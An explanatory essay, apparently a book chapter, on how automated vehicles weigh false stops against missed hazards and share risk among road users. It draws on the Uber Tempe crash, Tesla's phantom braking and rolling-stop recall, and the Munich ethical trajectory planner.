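Assigning dollar values to false stops and fatal misses does not settle when the car should brake. Goodall quotes two figures that the US Department of Transportation used at the time: $9.1 million to prevent one death and $26.44 for an hour of personal travel. If a false stop costs one passenger five seconds and nothing else, it costs less than four cents, and a fatal miss costs about 250 million times as much. By this calculation, the car should brake whenever the chance of a fatal miss is at least one in 250 million, so it would hardly move.

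The result is so extreme because the calculation leaves out the people a false stop can hurt. Suppose one false stop in 100,000 causes a fatal crash from behind, and every miss kills. The ratio falls to about 100,000, and the money value of a life cancels out because there are deaths on both sides. The designer is now weighing a pedestrian's life against a following driver's, and people may reasonably disagree about whether the two risks should count equally. The pedestrian is not protected by a vehicle and gains nothing from the trip. The following driver has a seat belt and may have been following too closely, but did not cause the false alarm. Giving the pedestrian double weight would halve the threshold.

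Setting a car to brake when there is a 5% chance that a hazard is real means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false stop, whether or not anyone at the company would defend that ratio. The threshold can also vary with the situation, since a false stop does less harm when nobody is close behind. Limiting the risk of a whole manoeuvre is a separate choice.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking her bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk, as KPBS (2019) reported. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's software was driving, with an employee at the wheel to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs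 the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
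| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown starts |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

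The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, roughly five times the car's shortest braking distance. But whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to deal with them and the operators met them routinely. In terms of the braking rule, the estimate of $p$ stayed near zero because of how Uber had built the prediction software, and no choice of threshold could have corrected that.

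Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Once the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could set off extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators do not say how many of those 25 followed a stop for a false alarm.

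After the one-second delay, the car braked hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within Uber's limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

The delay used up nearly all the remaining distance. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it would stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might have stopped the car just short of her or made the impact slight.

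Removing only the delay would have achieved little, because the software still would not have braked hard for a crash it could not avoid. Even if Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften the impact, its limit on how quickly braking could increase (jerk) meant the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

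Uncertainty can justify a brief wait for better data, but it is a poor reason for not braking to make a crash less severe, because by then Uber's software had already spent one second verifying the hazard. Unless that check was unreliable, Uber's rule treated impacts at 39 mph and 20 mph as equally bad.

### The missing backups

The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing gave her enough time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research in the United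 Kingdom repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

With the factory brake off, Uber relied on the operator to do any hard braking that its software withheld. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking, and its only warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

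A human monitor makes a software miss less dangerous, but only if the monitor is watching. Suppose an uncorrected miss is 1,000 times worse than a false stop. An operator who catches 99 misses in 100 would reduce the ratio to 10 and raise the braking threshold from 0.1% to about 9%. An operator who looks away 34% of the time, and catches everything otherwise, would reduce the ratio only to 340, which gives a threshold of about 0.3%. Uber had little basis for assuming the higher catch rate. It had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the operator videos. The investigators also cite research showing that people monitor automation poorly and get worse at it as failures become rarer.

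The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the braking rules in its statement of cause, but it did conclude in its findings that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

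Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on, put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

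When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Most of that improvement came from better detection and prediction, which can reduce misses without adding false stops. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the suppression, but it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25. At the lower speed, a car needs far less distance to stop and has more time to check a doubtful object, so the result does not show that the original worry about false alarms was unfounded.

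### False braking in Teslas

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2022) that opened the case lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla for information, it had received 758 complaints (NHTSA, 2022). The braking happened while Tesla's driver-assistance features controlled the car's speed under human supervision, and NHTSA treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking.

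NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act (*ODI Resume*, 2026). By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA and Tesla had together received about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

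The regulator found no crashes or injuries, which puts a rough limit on how dangerous such a false stop is. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. Here that means fewer than one crash in about 8,600 reported incidents, provided owners would have reported any crash. The limit may not hold for a driverless car, because nobody can press the accelerator.

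Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen and fallen with news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so publicity affects these counts.

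The closing document does not explain how the updates worked. Tesla may have improved the detection of real obstacles, or it may have required stronger evidence before braking, which would also reduce complaints but would make the cars miss more real hazards. Telling these apart would require counts of missed hazards from before and after the updates, which the document does not give. The regulator closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

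### Injuries from sudden braking

A false stop can injure someone without a collision. In August 2026, the technology site TechCrunch published an investigation of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, the robotaxi companies owned by Alphabet and Amazon. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 of these injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, based on workplace-safety records obtained by TechCrunch. Zoox drivers said that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes because the system had wrongly detected something on the road.

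Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Hard braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles of driving with human operators. Zoox said it took worker injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

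False stops did not cause all of these injuries. Richman describes a Waymo car that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. If the children were in danger, the car was right to brake, even though the driver was hurt. In another case, the injury came from a turning steering wheel, which bent a driver's hand until he heard a crack. The total also depends on how much the companies test. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the rate per mile may not have risen. Even so, months off work are much worse than a few lost seconds, and a designer who counts a false stop only as discomfort will set the threshold for braking too low.

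Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers about 171 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to December 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison counts crashes that were another driver's fault, so it includes rear-end collisions after a false stop. It does not cover test drivers, or people hurt by hard braking when nothing hits the car.

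The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that NHTSA was investigating Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. Braking on weak evidence can protect a pedestrian ahead but endanger a motorcyclist behind, who also has no vehicle body for protection. A car with rear-facing sensors could require stronger evidence before braking hard when a motorcycle is close behind, but its designer would then have to decide how much of the rider's risk to transfer to the person who may be in the road ahead.

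## How much risk may the car impose, and on whom?

A car moves risk from one person to another even when its sensors have identified everything around it correctly. Suppose an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a truck approaches in the other lane. If the car passes close to the cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the risk. If it leaves more room, its own passengers come nearer to the truck. The car can also stay behind the cyclist, which delays its passengers and everyone behind them.

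Passing more slowly would make a collision with the cyclist less severe, but it would also keep the car in the oncoming lane longer. To gain 40 metres on a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, the car needs 4.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 9.6 seconds at 35 km/h.

Cars also shift risk by where they drive within their lane. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a car on a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this would shift some crashes from truck drivers to people in small cars, who never agreed to it. Goodall thinks this may well be legal but seems unfair. He has a similar worry about cars that leave a longer gap behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash. Those vehicles tend to be heavy, so more of the crashes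 would involve small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

### Small shifts in a large fleet

Few passengers would notice if a software setting made their car pass cyclists ten centimetres closer. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare such settings to bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of a vehicle. A bull bar protects the vehicle but makes a collision more dangerous for pedestrians. According to Transport Victoria, an Australian state authority, a vehicle with a bull bar can kill a pedestrian at half the speed of one without. After a single crash, it is hard to tell whether the pedestrian would have survived without the bar. The effect becomes clear only from comparing many crashes, and the same is true of planning software that steers slightly too close to cyclists.

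It can take many crashes to show which of two passing distances is safer. Two hypothetical fleets each overtake cyclists a billion times a year. The first hits 1 cyclist in every 10 million passes, or 100 a year. The second drives a little closer and hits 1.2 in every 10 million, or 120 a year. A person who overtook 1,000 cyclists a year would hit one about every 10,000 years, so no individual could learn from experience which distance was safer. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 collisions between the fleets in one year, so it would take a little over two years of data to be reasonably sure that their collision rates differed.

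Carmakers have a reason to favour their customers in ways that are hard to detect. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, warns that a company could make its software more protective of passengers than the law allows. It could not advertise this, but the model might get a reputation for it, and the software might be too complex for anyone to prove the company intended it. He suggests that governments or the industry test how cars behave.

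### How the Munich planner works

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an open-source planner, built at the Technical University of Munich, that calculates these risks for each person and weighs them explicitly. The planner repeats a cycle of four steps.

It begins by generating many candidate paths and calculating every road user's risk on each of them, again as probability times harm. To get the probability, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely movement and how far the real one may stray from it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and speeds $v_A$ and $v_B$, and collide at an angle $\alpha$, their relative speed $v_{\text{rel}}$ and the change for A are:

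$$v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_B^2 + v_A^2 - 2v_B v_A\cos\alpha}, \qquad \Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}}\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Suppose a 1,500 kg car driving at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h. If the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2. If the same car hits a 15-tonne truck head-on, with both driving at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by 91 km/h and the truck's by 9. Moving closer to oncoming traffic to give the cyclist more room therefore exposes the car's passengers to a crash that is perhaps less likely but far worse for them.

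Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert the speed change into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm score. They fitted a separate curve for people with no vehicle around them. They left out age and sex, and they did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In the records, hits on the driver's side looked worse than hits on the other side only because that side is occupied more often, so they made the model symmetrical. A person's risk on a path is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along it.

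In the second step, the planner sorts the paths into four validity levels. The lowest level contains paths the car cannot physically drive. The next contains paths that lead to a predicted collision, the third contains paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains valid paths. The planner keeps only the paths in the highest level that isn't empty.

It then scores the remaining paths. For valid paths, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is valid, it counts only risk. The car then starts along the path with the lowest cost and repeats the cycle at the next time step.

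### Maximum acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk is a soft constraint. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments already set such limits indirectly, since a speed limit or a minimum following distance accepts some risk to keep traffic flowing. The Munich threshold applies directly to the calculated risk, so it can prevent a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre without a special rule about cyclists.

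In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) tested this in a simulation with a slow scooter on a country road and oncoming trucks. Without a threshold, the car overtook because the penalty for driving far below its target speed outweighed the risk. With a threshold of one in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter. He also found that the planner must look far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not assess the risk of overtaking in advance and might begin a manoeuvre that it should have avoided.

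Limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit the total risk. If a fleet overtook a billion times, each time at just under the permitted risk of one in 10 million, the expected harm could total almost 100 times the worst possible injury.

### Two ways past a cyclist

The threshold does not determine how the planner should divide risk among the paths that remain. For this, the Munich formula combines four terms, where $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$ and $n$ is the number of road users:

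$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

- $J_B$, overall risk, is the average of everyone's risk.
- $J_E$, equality, is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- $J_M$, the worst-off term, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it into line with the other terms.
- $J_R$, responsibility, adds up $r_iR_i$ for everyone, where $r_i$ runs from 0 for a person with no responsibility for the danger to just under 1. Subtracting it makes the risk to a responsible person count for less.

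The first two terms alone can already disagree. Suppose the car can pass the cyclist in two ways, with these risks in arbitrary units:

| Path | Risk to the car's passengers | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (more room) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B (closer) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses path A, although B has the lower overall risk. B's average risk is 0.5 lower than A's, but its difference in risk is 3 higher, so the planner chooses B only if the designer weights overall risk more than six times as heavily as equality.

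A maximum acceptable risk of 4.5 for any one person rules out path B regardless of the weights, because the cyclist's risk on that path is 5. A stricter threshold can make path B available again. If the designer lowers the threshold to 3.5 and these are the only two paths, both exceed it, so the choice between them depends only on the weights. A designer who weights overall risk seven times as heavily as equality then gets path B.

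The equality term can also make someone less safe without helping anyone. Add a path C with a risk of 4 for the passengers and 1 for the cyclist. It is better than A for the cyclist and no worse for the passengers, but with equal weights its total is 5.5, higher than A's, so the planner still takes A. To avoid this, the designer must weight overall risk more than twice as heavily as equality. Geisslinger acknowledges the general problem in his thesis, with an example in which a planner that considered only equality would choose certain, severe harm to two people over a small risk to one. This is one reason he combines several principles.

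### Who gained and who lost

Geisslinger and colleagues gave equal weights to the overall-risk, equality and worst-off terms in their planner. They ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios from several countries, some recorded and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk.

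Judged by the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the standard planner did worst for every group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less. In the crashes that occurred, however, the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to people outside the car, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

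In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with survey weights of 0.53 for overall risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. He also tested each principle on its own. The table shows the total harm scores from all the crashes, separating vulnerable road users (mainly pedestrians and cyclists) from people in other vehicles.

| Planner | Own passengers | People in other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
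|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Overall risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half. Harm to its own passengers rose, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about twice as much. Total harm fell by only 2%, a difference that a single crash could reverse.

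Minimising overall risk alone produced nearly the same result as the full combination, so most of the benefit for cyclists came from counting their risk at all. Used alone, the worst-off principle did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, even though it is meant to protect the people most exposed to injury. It ignores probability, so it may avoid a very unlikely death by accepting a likely injury.

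Geisslinger also reports that an observer could hardly tell the selfish planner's path from the ethical planner's in any one scenario. This supports the bull-bar comparison, since paths that looked almost the same led to a clear difference in harm to cyclists.

The simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the vehicle behind might drive into it if it slowed down. The responsibility term could not be tested because only the automated vehicle could act to avoid a crash. Lowering the threshold for maximum acceptable risk from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reduced the total harm from 14.13 to 12.00, but at one in a million it rose again to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the fixed traffic, in which a car that slows or stops to avoid risk can cause more crashes.

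The risk estimates also covered only uncertainty about where other road users would go and left out sensing errors like those in the Tempe crash. Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend a value for the threshold or a final set of weights, which they think society should agree on. Their university announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Risk from the other person's side

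A car coming up behind a cyclist may be tracking the cyclist precisely, but the cyclist cannot see the car or know what it is about to do, and may swerve around a pothole just as the car draws level. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners, including the Munich one, miss this difference because they calculate risk only from the car's point of view.

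They also say, wrongly, that the Munich planner ignores differences in severity. Its formula gives the cyclist a far larger speed change than the car. They are right that it does not account for how well other people can predict the car. Their own planner estimates this and can switch between three ways of counting risk. The egoistic setting uses the risk of each collision from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting uses the risk from the other road users' perspectives, and the collective setting averages the two.

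Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging points and a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the calculated risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car.

The collective setting did not always make the car more cautious. The car accelerated and merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they could not. By the same approach, the car would pass the cyclist more slowly or with more room when the cyclist is unlikely to have noticed it.

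These results depend on a guess about what other road users know, because models of how they predict an automated vehicle hardly exist yet. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels. The other vehicles did not react in this simulation either. The percentages describe risk as the planner calculates it, and a planner usually scores well on a quantity it minimises. Whether cyclists would have fewer crashes remains untested.

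Other critics object to the choice of principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) argued that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) repeats a related complaint, that it is unclear how the designers of such planners selected the principles or how the software resolves conflicts between them. Conflict alone is not a strong objection, because a weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts. But the moral decision then depends entirely on the weights, and the principles give no guidance on how to set them.

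### What the public prefers

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans to position an automated vehicle between two other road users. Each person saw one situation and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a crash, and moving closer to either road user made a collision with them more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

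People moved the car from the middle toward the vehicle with fewer people inside, even though staying in the middle would have been the best way to avoid a crash. The more unequal the numbers were, the further they moved it. They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the automated vehicle, so they accepted a higher chance of their own death to make a worse crash less likely.

This differs from an earlier finding about unavoidable crashes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted others to buy them, but preferred for themselves cars that would protect passengers no matter what. People may be more willing to accept a small risk for others' sake than certain death. Both studies asked about imaginary cars, so respondents did not have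 to take the risks they accepted.

Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but when each side had only one person, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The survey could not show how much extra room people would give cyclists for being easier to injure, because every collision was equally fatal. It also excluded more than half of its 4,104 participants for failing at least one of two questions that checked whether they understood the situation.

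Geisslinger took the weights in his thesis from a survey that did not mention cars. Participants saw nine pairs of options, each giving two people a probability and a degree of harm, and chose the option they found morally better. They did not know which person they might be, an idea Geisslinger took from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging social rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of the 247 participants, compared with about 7% for random answers.

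Participants disagreed widely, especially about how much the worst-off should count, which the averages don't show. Most were German men in their twenties, whom Geisslinger had reached largely through social media. On average, they gave the worst-off principle about a third of the total weight, without seeing how it would work in traffic. There, it caused nearly twice as much harm as minimising overall risk.

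Even an accurate survey would not settle whether passengers owe the cyclist anything. Goodall explains that American common law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. His example is an automated vehicle waiting at a crosswalk while a distracted driver approaches from behind. The automated vehicle could pull aside to avoid being hit, but the other car might then hit a pedestrian in the crosswalk. The law makes an exception for people who caused the danger, and overtaking is closer to this exception because the car creates the danger to save its passengers time, while the cyclist gains nothing. This is a good reason to let the passengers bear more of the risk, or to wait behind the cyclist.

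### People judged responsible

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to create the danger. Breaking a traffic rule counts, as does having had more room to avoid the crash. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share of the responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. The software detects violations by computing the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally. If a collision would happen outside a cyclist's area, the software can treat the cyclist as responsible.

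Geisslinger and colleagues give two reasons for this. Somebody has to bear the risk, and it seems unfair to put it on a person who has done nothing wrong to protect one who has. Pedestrians might also learn to step in front of automated vehicles, knowing that the cars will stop.

In the version posted in July 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract $w_BJ_R$ without dividing it by the number of road users, an error that could have made the term dangerous. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of $0.5w_B$ in the average. If a cyclist's responsibility is 0.6, subtracting $0.6w_B$ leaves a weight of $-0.1w_B$, so extra danger to the cyclist counts as a gain in this part of the formula. The formula above avoids this by including the division from Geisslinger's thesis.

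The corrected term can still change what the car does. In the two-path example, suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and the software sets responsibility at 0.5. The car then chooses path B if overall risk has more than three times the weight of equality, instead of more than six times. The ratio of the survey weights is about 4.4, so if only these terms count, the car passes closer to a cyclist who has broken a rule than to one who hasn't.

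Geisslinger concedes that people may see this as punishment. It would be a strange punishment, because riding without a signal would bring a higher chance of serious injury, without a hearing or a legal limit. It would be a weak deterrent, since cyclists would not know that the car had changed its path. The software also cannot tell why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker, who would look just like a careless one. They leave open how much responsibility each violation should carry.

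The responsibility term would also reduce protection for people whose movements are already hard for software to predict, such as pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Even if the car in Tempe had recognised Elaine Herzberg in time, a planner with this term might have given her safety less weight because of where she was crossing.

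## May the software break traffic rules to drive as people do?

Other road users often break traffic rules, and designers have to decide whether a self-driving car may break them too. Google's engineers faced this question at four-way stops, where every driver must stop before going on. Many drivers only slow down, and Google's early cars had difficulty because they waited for the others to stop completely.

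### Traffic law as a cost

Gerdes and Thornton use the four-way stop as evidence that people don't treat traffic laws as absolute limits. Drivers on American highways commonly exceed the speed limit and would be surprised to get a ticket for going a few miles per hour over it. In towns, they cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. In each case, the driver weighs the rule against time, safety and the flow of traffic.

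Driving 30 miles at 70 mph instead of 65 saves two minutes, worth about 87 cents at the $26.44 an hour that the US Department of Transportation once used to value travel time. If the odds of a $200 ticket on such a trip were 1 in 1,000, a figure invented for this example, the expected fine would be 20 cents, and a driver who considered only these two amounts would speed.

Gerdes and Thornton give a practical reason for making traffic law a cost in software too. People expect travel times that depend on applying the rules loosely, so cars that applied them rigidly would slow everybody down, and the public might reject the cars. Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this increased safety. Even so, Gerdes and Thornton find the idea of programming a car to bend the law "somewhat unsettling".

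In 2018, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, invited comments on three cases in which an automated vehicle might break a rule: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit and edging through pedestrians. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a law-journal commentary, the commission cited the tolerance British police already apply to speeding, 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. That would allow 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph in a 70 mph zone.

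### One driver's lapse and a fleet's setting

A driver who speeds pays the fine and shares the danger, but a company designer who sets a car to speed usually does neither. The penalty that restrains human drivers therefore doesn't restrain the designer in choosing how much weight to give the speed limit. Some human drivers also keep to the limit while others exceed it by a little or a lot, so the police can concentrate on the worst. If every car used the British tolerance, a 30 mph limit would become a 35 mph limit.

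D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Stanford and Ford, argue that automated vehicles should obey any rule that the traffic code states explicitly, except to avoid a collision. A company whose cars speed cannot defend itself legally by pointing out that people routinely speed. Cars that obey the law would also give lawmakers more control, because a lower speed limit would slow the cars directly, whereas human drivers may ignore it. If developers choose which laws the cars follow, the public has no say.

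In the 2023 Stanford HAI interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes, who co-wrote both papers, rejects "naturalistic driving", in which software speeds because people do. He now thinks only the need to avoid a collision can justify breaking the law.

His earlier worry about obstructing traffic remains, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. They propose that a developer who thinks a rule does nothing for safety should take it up with regulators. This is slower than changing a weight in the software, but other people can see the proposal and object to it. It works well for speed limits, which a regulator can raise, but less well for rules that people bend only at particular moments, such as when a van blocks the lane.

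### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs on purpose. The feature, called "rolling stop", was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the regulator, gives the conditions under which a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph:

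- The owner had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. According to CarExpert, the rolling stop came with a profile named Assertive, which also followed the car in front more closely and changed lanes more often.

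Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall the software. The recall covered 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through an update. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was there. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but it had first released the feature to a limited group of early users, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence of what would happen in a large fleet.

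A full stop delays the passengers very little. A car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses 1.25 seconds by stopping instead of rolling on at 5.6 mph, plus any time it stands still. If each of the 53,822 cars rolled through ten stops a day, their owners would together save about 187 hours a day. If the software also failed to detect a pedestrian at one stop in a million, a car somewhere in the fleet would roll towards an undetected person about once every two days. At that speed the pedestrian could often step aside or the driver could brake, but a full stop would give both more time to do so. Tesla's conditions relied on the software detecting people, so they lacked the protection that a stop sign gives to people whom a driver has missed.

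NHTSA acted without waiting for a crash. It said the legal ban on selling cars with unsafe defects covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe", according to a Reuters report quoted by TheBlaze. The recall form lists the defect as present in 100% of the affected cars, and the cause it gives is the way Tesla had designed the feature to work.

### From a speed setting to a personality

Tesla still offers a choice of driving styles. In earlier versions of Full Self-Driving, owners could set a maximum speed, for example 10% or 15% above the limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced this setting with named profiles. There are now five, from Sloth to Mad Max, and each determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes Tesla as saying that Mad Max "comes with higher speeds and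 more frequent lane changes than HURRY", the next profile down.

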